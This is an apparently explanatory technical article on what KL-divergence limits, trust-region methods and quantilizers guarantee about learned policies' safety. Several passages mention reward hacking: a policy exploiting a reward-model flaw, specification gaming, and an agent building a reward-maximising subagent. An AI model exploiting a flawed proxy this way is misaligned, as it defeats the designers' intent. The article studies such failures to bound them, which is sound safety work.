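# KL-divergence bounds on learned policies: what they guarantee and under which assumptions

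## What KL divergence between two policies measures and implies

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and collecting reward, designers use it to keep a newly trained system close to an older one whose behaviour they know. The reward nearly always captures what the designers want imperfectly, and a system that pursues it hard enough may score well in ways nobody intended. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting KL divergence as a way to keep the system where the reward is still accurate enough to follow.

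The safety that a limit on the KL divergence provides can largely be calculated from a few inequalities, most of them much older than modern machine learning. Each inequality turns a value of the KL divergence into a statement about what the trained system may do, and each holds only under certain conditions.

### Two policies and two directions

A policy gives a probability for each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training produces the learned policy, which designers keep close to a reference policy, also called the base, prior or initial policy. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states or observations and actions in one episode, such as one drive, one game or one written answer.

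For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, averaged under the first distribution. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) cites as Gibbs' inequality.

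*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2024) interprets the KL divergence in terms of an observer who watches the actions and tries to tell which of the two policies is producing them. If it is the learned policy, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for that policy that the observer can expect to collect. At 0.01 nats, an episode provides almost no evidence, while at 10 nats it typically shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

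The order of the two distributions matters. Take a robot with two actions, wait and push. The reference policy pushes 1% of the time and the learned policy 50% of the time. Then

KL(learned‖reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats,

KL(reference‖learned) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

If pushing becomes a one-in-a-million action under the reference while the learned policy stays the same, KL(learned‖reference) rises to 6.2 nats. KL(reference‖learned) reaches only 0.69 and can never exceed ln 2, however rare pushing becomes. So KL(learned‖reference) rises sharply when the learned policy takes up an action that the reference almost never takes, and it is infinite if the reference never takes that action. KL(reference‖learned) mostly reflects actions that the reference takes and the learned policy has dropped.

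This is why safety arguments normally use KL(learned‖reference), and why unqualified "KL" means that direction here. Cohen and colleagues call it the safety-conscious choice because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference stay very unlikely. That is true if the divergence is small enough, and the numbers below show how small. The argument also applies only to closeness to the reference. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy close to a reference that imitates a trusted person may not be close to that person.

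### From single steps to whole trajectories

An episode can contain thousands of decisions, and the harm may lie in the sequence rather than in any one of them. The divergence between trajectories is then the relevant one, and it turns out to be easy to compute. Write π for the learned policy, ρ for the reference, s for states, a for actions and T for the rules by which the environment moves from one state to the next. The probability of a trajectory under π is the product

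T(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · T(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

Under ρ it is the same product with ρ in place of π. When one product is divided by the other, every factor T appears both above and below the line and drops out. What remains is a product of ratios π(a|s)/ρ(a|s), one for each step, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Averaging the sum over the trajectories of the learned policy gives

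KL(trajectories) = expected sum over steps of KL( π(·|s) ‖ ρ(·|s) ),

with the expectation over states that the learned policy visits. This is the chain rule for KL divergence applied to policies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves it as a lemma in exactly these steps. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives the same sum for systems whose dynamics contain Gaussian noise, so the environment need not be deterministic for the cancellation to work. Both policies must only face the same starting conditions and the same rules.

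The environment still determines which states the learned policy visits and how often, and therefore how much weight each step's divergence receives in the sum. A policy that stays close to its reference in a simulator may visit different states outside it, so the sum has to be recomputed there. The sum is also an average over chance events. Cohen and colleagues use a stricter definition that takes the maximum over everything the agent might observe, so that the limit holds whatever the agent observes.

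KL divergence accumulates over the steps of a trajectory. A learned policy that differs from its reference by 0.001 nats per step looks almost identical to it at any given step, but over 10,000 steps the trajectory divergence is 10 nats. If one paper reports the mean KL per step and another reports the total per episode, their figures for the same policy can therefore differ by a factor of 10,000.

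Discounting also hides the accumulation. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discounts the per-step penalty at the same rate as the reward, so later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the drift in the example comes to about 0.1 nats in the training objective, although the two trajectory distributions are still 10 nats apart.

### What a KL limit implies for one event

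Designers usually care about some particular event: the robot hits a person, or the model gives out instructions for a weapon. A limit on trajectory KL implies a limit on the probability of any such event. The proof uses the chain rule a second time, now in its general form. Let X record whether the event happened and let Z be everything else about the trajectory. Then

KL(X and Z together) = KL(X alone) + expected KL(Z given X).

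The last term cannot be negative, so the divergence for X alone is at most the divergence for the full trajectory. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds because summarising an outcome cannot add evidence about the distribution that produced it. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the inequality this way, and the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list it among the basic properties of divergence.

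If the event has probability q under the reference and p under the learned policy, the inequality reads

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ KL(learned‖reference).

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove a version that covers any quantity between 0 and 1, with p and q as its two averages. They apply it to bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. They compare one strategy in two environments rather than two policies in one environment, so the strategy's factors cancel instead of the environment's.

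The largest p that satisfies the inequality is the highest probability a given divergence allows. The table lists this limit for an event with a probability of one in a million under the reference and for one with a probability of 1%. The last column gives the looser limit from Pinsker's inequality, explained below.

| KL(learned‖reference) | Highest p if q is one in a million | Highest p if q is 1% | Largest shift by Pinsker |
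|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 2.7% | 7 points |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 8% | 22 points |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 36% | 71 points |
| 2 nats | 18% | 58% | 100 points |
| 10 nats | 76% | no limit | no limit |

A policy can be close to the reference in KL divergence and still make a rare accident much more likely. One nat over a whole episode is a small divergence by the standards of the step-by-step example above, but it allows an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference to happen almost one time in ten. At 10 nats, the accident may happen in most episodes. Once the divergence reaches ln(1/q), it no longer limits the event's probability. This threshold is 13.8 nats for the rarer event and 4.6 nats for the more common one.

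Making an event rarer under the reference policy lowers the bound on p only a little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of q. In a slightly looser form of the inequality, p is at most (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q). At a divergence of 1 nat, the tighter form allows a probability of up to 9.5% for an event that is one in a million under the reference, and 5.9% for one that is one in a billion. A likelihood-ratio cap, which limits how many times more probable any outcome may become, would lower the maximum probability by the full factor of a thousand.

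A learned policy can reach the limit set by the inequality if it controls every random choice in the episode, as a language model does when it writes an answer. It does so by multiplying the probability of every trajectory that contains the event by one factor and the probability of every other trajectory by another, which makes the term for Z zero. Improving on the bounds in the table therefore requires a further assumption about the policy, the environment or the event.

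A KL bound can protect against rare events, but it has to be very tight. To keep the probability of the one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand, the divergence over the whole episode must stay under about 0.006 nats. In an episode of 10,000 steps, that is an average of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ nats per step.

The inequality applies to good and bad events alike. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to correct answers in mathematics. To go from solving a problem 1% of the time to solving it half the time, a model must move at least 1.61 nats from where it began, the same figure as in the robot example. A KL limit tight enough to exclude rare disasters therefore also excludes most large improvements on tasks the reference policy rarely gets right.

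### Averages, bounded and unbounded

Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but less precise bound. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its average under the learned policy differs from its average under the reference policy by at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. The quantity may be a success rate, the share of answers that a judge marks unsafe, or the probability of an event. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* gives the version for events with an extra factor of ln 2 under the root, because it measures KL in bits. Using nats in that formula makes the limit about 17% too low.

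*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in the rate of unsafe answers between two policies. The paper applies the inequality to each prompt and then averages the results. The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the bound depends only on the mean KL over prompts. For example, if the mean is 0.02 nats, the unsafe rate can change by at most 10 percentage points.

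When the KL divergence is 2 nats or more, the square root in Pinsker's inequality is at least 1. The bound is then vacuous, because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1 anyway. At 2 nats, the event inequality still limits the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 18%. Pinsker's inequality is a poor tool for rare events because it treats a move from 0% to 7% like a move from 50% to 57%, although the first requires a much larger KL divergence.

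Reward often has no natural upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that typical reward models for language end in a layer that outputs an unbounded number, so that Pinsker's inequality does not apply to them. The tool for this case is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Extremization of mutual information* uses in a proof that KL divergence is convex. For every function f of the outcome,

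average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln( average of exp(f) under Q ),

and some choice of f brings the two sides as close together as one likes. Put f = λr, where r is the reward and λ a positive number of one's choosing, and divide by λ:

average reward under learned ≤ ( KL + ln( average of exp(λr) under reference ) ) / λ.

The average of exp(λr) is called an exponential moment, and everything depends on whether it is finite. If the reward under the reference has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the exponential moment (with the mean of r subtracted first) is at most λ²σ²/2. The gain over the reference is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives

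gain in average reward ≤ σ √(2 KL).

Mroueh obtains this bound and, for somewhat heavier tails, a weaker one with an added term proportional to the KL. The square-root bound never becomes vacuous in the way that Pinsker's does. It allows a gain of two standard deviations at 2 nats, about four and a half at 10 nats, and ten at 50 nats. If the reward is exactly Gaussian under the reference, the bound is attainable, because shifting a Gaussian by m produces a KL of exactly m²/(2σ²) nats.

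When the exponential moment is infinite for every positive λ, the right-hand side is infinite too, and the formula gives no limit. This happens with heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Bounding a loss instead of a gain means applying the formula to −r, which requires a finite exponential moment of −r for some positive λ. If the reward has a light upper tail and a heavy lower tail, the formula therefore limits how much better the learned policy can be but not how much worse.

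### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most readers will have met KL divergence, if at all, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant. It begins with a pre-trained model. People compare or rate its answers, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements, a second network that predicts how much people would like a given answer. They then train the language model to maximise

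average reward − β · KL(learned‖reference),

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this last stage. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its price: every nat of divergence costs β units of reward.

If one treats the whole answer to a prompt as a single action, the best possible policy has a closed form. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give it as

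optimum(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where y is an answer and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward; statisticians call this exponential tilting. The derivation takes two lines. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(optimum(y)/reference(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute that into the objective. For any policy π the objective becomes

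β ln Z − β · KL(π‖optimum).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the KL is zero, so the optimal π is the one that makes the KL zero. Z is the exponential moment of the reward under the reference, with λ = 1/β, so the same finiteness condition applies. If Z is infinite, the penalised problem has no optimum of this form.

Halving the KL coefficient β can turn an occasional fault into the optimal policy's usual answer. Suppose one answer in a million under the reference policy exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1, while all others score 0. With β = 0.1, the odds of that answer grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives it 2.2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is exp(20), and the policy gives it 99.8% of the time.

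Substituting the same expression for r also shows that the exact gain in average reward at the optimum is β times the sum of the two KL divergences, learned‖reference and reference‖learned. This is the main theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. In the example with β = 0.1, the divergences are 0.194 and 0.022 nats, and a tenth of their sum is 0.0216, which matches the rise in average reward. Their claim that the identity disproves the square-root scaling reported in earlier work seems too strong. Mroueh's square root is an upper limit for any policy, whereas the identity applies only to the penalised optimum, and for Gaussian rewards the two give the same number.

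Trained models may not reach the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with the theoretical best on a safety task and a summarisation task, and both achieved clearly less reward at the same KL divergence. In tasks with several steps and chance events, the closed-form optimum may also be unattainable, because a policy can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of the chance events.

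### Budget, penalty and measurement

A KL budget is an upper limit on the total divergence over an episode. Mroueh compares the budgeted problem with the penalised one and notes that their solutions have the same tilted form. For each budget, some penalty coefficient gives an optimal policy whose divergence equals the budget. This correspondence does not necessarily make the choice between a budget and a penalty a matter of convenience.

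The choice between a KL budget and a KL penalty affects what can be guaranteed. With a budget, the designer knows the KL limit before training starts and can work out the permitted accident rate from it. With a penalty, the designer sets only the coefficient β, and the KL then depends on how much reward the policy can gain by diverging from the reference. The strongest bound available in advance is that, if the learned policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, its KL is at most its gain in average reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 20 nats, which is too high to rule out an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. If rewards are unbounded, the KL has no limit that can be known in advance.

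Practice often lies between the two. Kwa and colleagues note that developers commonly adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target value. This resembles a budget, but the KL may exceed the target, and theorems that assume it doesn't would then not apply.

The third possibility is that nobody limited the KL but somebody measured it afterwards. The inequalities apply regardless of why a divergence is small, so an accurate measurement would serve as well as a budget. However, accurate measurement is difficult. Latif and colleagues logged a KL estimate during their GRPO runs, but the training code drew its samples with settings that favour likelier tokens and computed the probabilities without those settings. They therefore treat the logged values as a diagnostic rather than an estimate of the divergence.

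### Questions for any KL guarantee

A claim that a policy "stays within so many nats" of another is incomplete without the two distributions being compared and the direction of the divergence. The distributions might be over single actions, full answers or trajectories, and the reference might be the policy that people actually trust or only a model of it. The direction matters because a small KL(reference‖learned) still leaves room for behaviour that the reference would almost never show.

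To interpret a KL value, one also has to know what it is averaged over. The average may cover, for example, steps, prompts, the states that one policy or the other visits, or the environment's chance events, and any of these averages can hide a large divergence in a few places. Any guarantee also depends on assumptions about whether the reward is bounded or has a finite exponential moment, and whether the policy faces the same rules and starting conditions in use as it did when the KL was computed.

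The assumption about the reference is perhaps the hardest to check. Every entry in the table above assumes that q is known. Testing alone would require about three million accident-free episodes to establish, with 95% confidence, that a reference policy causes an accident less than once in a million episodes.

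## Trust-region policy optimization: the improvement guarantee and its step size

In trust-region methods, the reference policy is the learned policy before the latest update. Training repeatedly collects episodes with the current policy and then changes the policy slightly, and the KL limit applies to each change separately. The guarantee is that no update lowers the average reward, so it does not require knowing how safe the reference is. The trust region is the neighbourhood of the current policy within which data from that policy still predict a changed policy's reward.

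### Predicting the effect of an update

A policy's return is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the return covers roughly the next 100 steps. The advantage A(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, minus the old policy's average return from s.

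Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the performance-difference lemma. For any two policies,

return(new) − return(old) = expected sum over t of γᵗ A(sₜ,aₜ),

where the new policy produces the states and actions, and A is the advantage under the old policy. To prove it, write A as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, V(s) is the old policy's return from state s, and s′ is the next state. In the sum every V cancels against its neighbour except the first, which leaves the new return minus the old one.

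The lemma is exact, but it averages over the states that the new policy would visit, and that policy has not been run yet. The surrogate objective instead averages over the states that the old policy visited, which are already in the data, and uses the new policy only to choose actions. The surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the true return. However, this does not determine how small the step must be.

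Kakade and Langford showed how to guarantee improvement for one kind of update. A greedy update switches, in every state, to the action with the highest estimated advantage, and if the estimates are wrong in some states, the new policy can be worse than the old one. They proposed a mixture that follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The gain from this mixture grows with α and the possible loss with α², so a small enough α always improves the policy if the greedy policy has a positive average advantage.

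Conservative policy iteration lets the greedy policy make a fraction α of the decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and R, returns and advantages are averages per step, and the greedy policy's average advantage is G, then α = (1−γ)G/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least G²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and G = 0.1, the greedy policy makes one decision in 4,000 and the average reward rises by at least 0.00125. The proof accounts for sampling error, so every update improves the return with a probability the designer chooses in advance. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the method still has no version for function approximators, such as neural networks, that keeps the per-step guarantee.

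### The bound and its squared horizon

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the argument from mixtures to any pair of policies:

return(new) ≥ surrogate(new) − C · (maximum over states of KL(old‖new)), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The maximum is the KL divergence in the state where the two policies differ most, however rarely either policy visits it. If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals the old return. Choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore cannot lower the return, however many times the step is repeated.

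The old policy comes first in this KL divergence, so it is KL(reference‖learned), the opposite of the usual order in safety arguments. The theorem holds for either order because its proof uses total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities), which is symmetric. The order still matters for rare actions. If KL(old‖new) is 0.01 in some state, the update can raise an action's probability there from almost zero to 1%. If KL(new‖old) is 0.01 instead, an action with a one-in-a-million probability can rise to only 0.16%.

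The squared horizon comes from counting pairs of steps at which the old and new policies choose different actions. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state. If both policies and the environment use the same random numbers, the draws can be arranged so that the policies choose the same action with probability at least 1−α at each step until they first disagree. Both are in the same state until then, so the surrogate accounts for the first disagreement correctly. Errors can arise only at later disagreements, because the new policy may by then have reached states that the old one would not have visited. An error at step t needs a disagreement before t, with probability at most αt, and another at t itself, with probability at most α. Adding up γᵗ · α · αt over all steps gives α²γ/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the steps at which the later disagreement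 can occur, and the other counts the steps at which the earlier one can. The factor 4ε bounds the error from each such pair, and α² is at most the largest KL divergence between the policies in any state.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous.

Much of the penalty of 396 comes from loose estimates in the last lines of the proof. A KL of 0.01 allows α = 0.1 in the inequality that Schulman and colleagues use. The proof then estimates the probability that the two policies have disagreed before step t as αt, which exceeds 1 after ten steps. Using the exact probability lowers the penalty to 36, and replacing the inequality with Pinsker's, which is tighter by a factor of two, lowers it to 25. That still exceeds the surrogate gain, which is at most 14 at this divergence.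 The sharper bound can guarantee an improvement only when the KL in every state is below about 0.0002 nats, compared with about 0.000013 nats for the published bound. Neither threshold depends on ε, because ε scales the gain and the penalty equally.

### What the working algorithm gives up

Schulman and colleagues knew that C leads to tiny steps, and the algorithm they ran, TRPO, departs from the theorem in three main ways.

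"Trust Region Policy Optimization" replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence, set to 0.01 in all its experiments, with γ = 0.99. The algorithm maximises the surrogate alone within this limit. This no longer guarantees monotonic improvement, because the surrogate may rise by less than the error that the limit allows.

The limit also applies to the mean KL over visited states instead of the maximum. The counting argument requires a disagreement probability of at most α in every state, which limiting the mean does not guarantee. The mean can be 0.01 nats when the KL is 1 nat in 1% of the states and zero elsewhere. In those states, the new policy could choose, 63% of the time, an action that the old policy almost never took. Schulman and colleagues compared the two limits on a cart-pole balancing task, the only task small enough for the maximum version. The maximum version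 learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved similarly. This is weak evidence for using the mean, because a policy with only six parameters can hardly change in a few states without changing in others.

Third, the algorithm estimates the advantages from samples, whereas the theorem assumes they are known exactly. Schulman and colleagues left out the estimation error for simplicity, noting that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would also apply.

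Part of the gap between theorem and algorithm has since closed. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a bound that uses an average divergence, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, develop it further. They show that one trust-region update with a mean KL of at most δ lowers the return by no more than

√(2δ) · γε′/(1−γ)²,

where ε′ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any one state. This holds for the mean KL and the fixed limit, though still with exact advantages. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 1, the permitted drop is 1,400, which is vacuous when returns cannot exceed 100. The bound becomes useful only if ε′ is very small, and ε′ is again a maximum over all states, so the worst state has not left the calculation.

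TRPO still learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits in simulation, while the same method with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to produce hopping or walking that moved forward. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO tends to improve monotonically, but that it needs a final check on each step to avoid occasional catastrophic drops in performance. The check shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the sampled KL is within the limit. The evidence for steady improvement is therefore empirical, and it comes from steps hundreds of times larger than the theorem covers.

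### Trust regions in practice

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested how closely trained systems follow the theory. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with TRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor that needs less computation. They chose the settings by search, and the best KL limits for TRPO on the three tasks were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13, four to thirteen times the original limit of 0.01.

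The results of Ilyas and colleagues most directly concern the sampled advantages. They compared gradients (the directions of steepest estimated improvement) computed from about 2,000 state-action pairs, the number used in each update, with gradients computed from ten million pairs. The two correlated poorly, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The networks that predict returns, which the algorithms use to compute advantages, were off by about 50%.

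They also measured true reward along the direction of each update, using a million state-action pairs per point. Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward rose together. Later, with the usual amount of data, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, so the mismatch came largely from too few samples. PPO's updates still consistently pointed towards lower true reward. The agents nevertheless improved overall during training, which the theory does not explain.

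PPO has no explicit KL limit. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the ratio further in the favourable direction does not increase the objective. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that clipping does not keep the policy's actual ratios within this range. At the start of an update all ratios equal 1, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping, and its size depends on the optimiser's settings.

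Their measurements on a simulated humanoid are consistent with this. The largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping range in both PPO and TRPO. The mean KL between successive policies still stayed low in PPO compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07, and TRPO stayed within that limit almost by construction. The agents had well-tuned settings, and a different learning rate could change the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises PPO users to track an approximate KL because destructive changes can happen despite clipping.

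Engstrom and colleagues then asked how much clipping contributes to PPO's higher scores. The standard PPO code also contains nine additions to the core algorithm, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. These additions also affect the trust region. Without them, the KL between successive policies drifted upwards during training, and with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Switching such additions on or off changed performance far more than switching between the TRPO and PPO update steps. According to the summary of this work in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO did about as well without clipping as with it. Good performance from PPO is therefore weak evidence that clipping is responsible. Both studies used small networks on simulated robots, and the relative effects of clipping and the other additions may differ for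 large language models.

Researchers continue to build on the theorem. Sun (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, replaces the KL limit with a limit on the largest probability ratio weighted by advantage, and proves that the new limit guarantees monotonic improvement. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the TRPO bound to language-model agents.

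### Safety costs and bad episodes

The performance-difference lemma works for any quantity that accumulates over time, including harm. Achiam and colleagues give each kind of harm a cost, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in a forbidden area, and require the expected discounted cost to stay below a limit d. Their method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), predicts both reward and cost with surrogates and accepts only updates whose predicted cost is within the limit. After each update the true expected cost is at most

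d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)²,

where ε_C plays the part of ε′ for costs. The excess has the same form as the possible drop in return, and with δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1 it is again 1,400. To keep the excess below 1 with the same γ and ε_C, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that satisfies the constraints exactly, provided the starting policy does, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small. In their simulated locomotion tasks CPO enforced the constraints successfully, although a bound this loose cannot account for that.

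Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, use the same result to justify staying close to an expert who behaves safely. The bound limits how far the return can fall below the expert's and, by the same formula, how far the costs can rise. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the result ensures a return at least as good as the expert's.

An expected cost can be low even if a few episodes go very badly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, therefore aim to raise a level that most episodes exceed. For a policy whose return has mean J and variance V, they use the level J − kV. An episode's return reaches this level with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of any policy. They prove that an idealised update never lowers the level.

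This is a limited form of worst-case protection. With ψ = 1, covering 99% of episodes requires a k of about 10, and covering all but one in a million requires a k of about 1,000, which puts the level 1,000 variances below the mean. If some policy earns the same return every time, ψ is 0 and the formula gives zero confidence, so Zhao and colleagues must assume ψ is positive. Raising the level also may not improve the worst 1% of episodes, since the level may lie far below their returns. Their practical algorithm makes the same substitutions as TRPO, with a fixed limit on the mean KL and averages over states where the theorem has maxima, so the proof does not cover it. They report that it achieved substantially better average and worst-case performance on simulated robots and Atari games.

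### Distance from the starting policy

The theorem compares each policy with the one before it, and after each update the new policy becomes the reference. The final policy could therefore be arbitrarily far from the first, even if every update satisfied the theorem.

Schulman and colleagues' robots drew their actions from a normal distribution. If updates move only its mean, although theirs could also change its width, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. After 200 updates in the same direction, the number they used for their robots, the mean has moved 28 standard deviations. The divergences of the individual updates add up to 2 nats, but the divergence between the first and last policies is 400 nats for a single decision, because it grows with the square of the number of updates. Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality,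 but this helps little. After 15 updates of 0.01 nats each, the resulting bound no longer rules out that the first and last policies have no overlap.

This drift from the starting policy is harmless if the reward captures everything the designers want, because a higher return then means a better policy. But the theorem only guarantees steady improvement on the reward, and if the reward is a flawed proxy, that improvement can come from exploiting the flaw. Guaranteeing that the trained policy inherits the starting policy's safety therefore requires a second limit, on the distance from a fixed policy. PPO training of language models usually includes such a limit as a KL penalty towards the starting model, although some developers replace that model during training.

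*Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) notes that constraining an update with a policy other than the one that generated the data breaks the monotonic-improvement guarantee. Its method keeps a trust region around each of the two policies and recovers the guarantee when the second policy is specially constructed, but the guarantee may fail for an arbitrary second policy.

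## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling: capping the likelihood ratio

A trust region limits each update but not the total distance from the starting policy. A quantilizer limits how many times more probable any action can be than under one fixed reference policy. This likelihood-ratio cap is stricter than a KL budget of the same size and protects much better against rare disasters.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that maximise a reward. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market. If its reward takes no account of market crashes, the agent may cause one.

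### Two theorems about expected cost

A quantilizer ranks the available actions by proxy reward and samples one at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. With q = 0.01, it samples from the highest-ranked actions that make up 1% of the reference policy's probability. An action can be a single move, a complete plan or a complete written answer. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 its behavior approaches always taking the highest-ranked action that the reference might take.

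Write π for the quantilizer and ρ for the reference. Then π(a) = ρ(a)/q for actions above the cut-off and 0 for actions below it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is never more than ρ(a)/q. For any cost function c that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under π = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (ρ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) · expected cost under ρ.

This proof holds whatever the cost measures, so nobody has to list the kinds of damage in advance. If plans written by people cause £50 of unintended damage on average, a 1% quantilizer choosing among such plans causes at most £5,000 on average. MIRI also points out that an agent that wants only a satisfactory level of reward might reach it by building a second agent that maximises reward. A quantilizer does this at most 1/q times as often as the reference, so it will rarely do so if the reference almost never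 does.

Taylor also proved that no other policy offers a better trade-off between proxy reward and guaranteed cost than a quantilizer, assuming the designer knows only that the cost is never negative and that its average under the reference ρ is at most k. If a policy's largest likelihood ratio is t, reached at action a*, then its worst-case expected cost is tk, because a cost of k/ρ(a*) on a* and zero elsewhere averages k under the reference and tk under the policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves both theorems.

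To guarantee a cost of at most k/q, a policy must therefore keep every ratio at or below 1/q. The quantilizer is the policy with the most proxy reward within this limit. It gives the best action 1/q times its reference probability, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

If a policy takes an action that the reference never takes, its worst-case cost has no limit. Carey points out that this matters when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Each exact angle has probability zero under the reference, so a policy that always picks one best angle has no guarantee, even if it chose that angle by weighing reward against resemblance to human driving. A quantilizer therefore has to choose at random to keep its guarantee.

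Alex Altair asked in 2023 why quantilizers do not also discard the very highest scores, where exploits of a flawed proxy seem most likely (his question is listed in *Quantilization*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong). The theorem, however, allows harmful actions to have any score. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead of from the top 10% uses only 9% of the reference distribution, which raises the cap on the likelihood ratio from 10 to about 11. It also lowers the expected proxy reward. Cutting off the top may still be better if the designer has reason to think that disasters cluster there, which the theorem does not assume.

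### The same KL divergence with and without a cap

A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats, from its reference. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, its chance under the quantilizer is at most 0.01%. For an arbitrary policy with the same divergence, the bound on single events in the first section allows a chance of up to about 38%.

The difference arises because the cap limits every ratio, while KL limits only the average logarithm of the ratios. A policy that reaches 38% makes the disaster about 380,000 times as probable and everything else 0.62 times as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are 12.85 and −0.48, and their weighted average is 4.6. The quantilizer has a ratio of 100 for every action it takes (apart from one that straddles the cut-off), so the average logarithm of its ratios is the same as the maximum.

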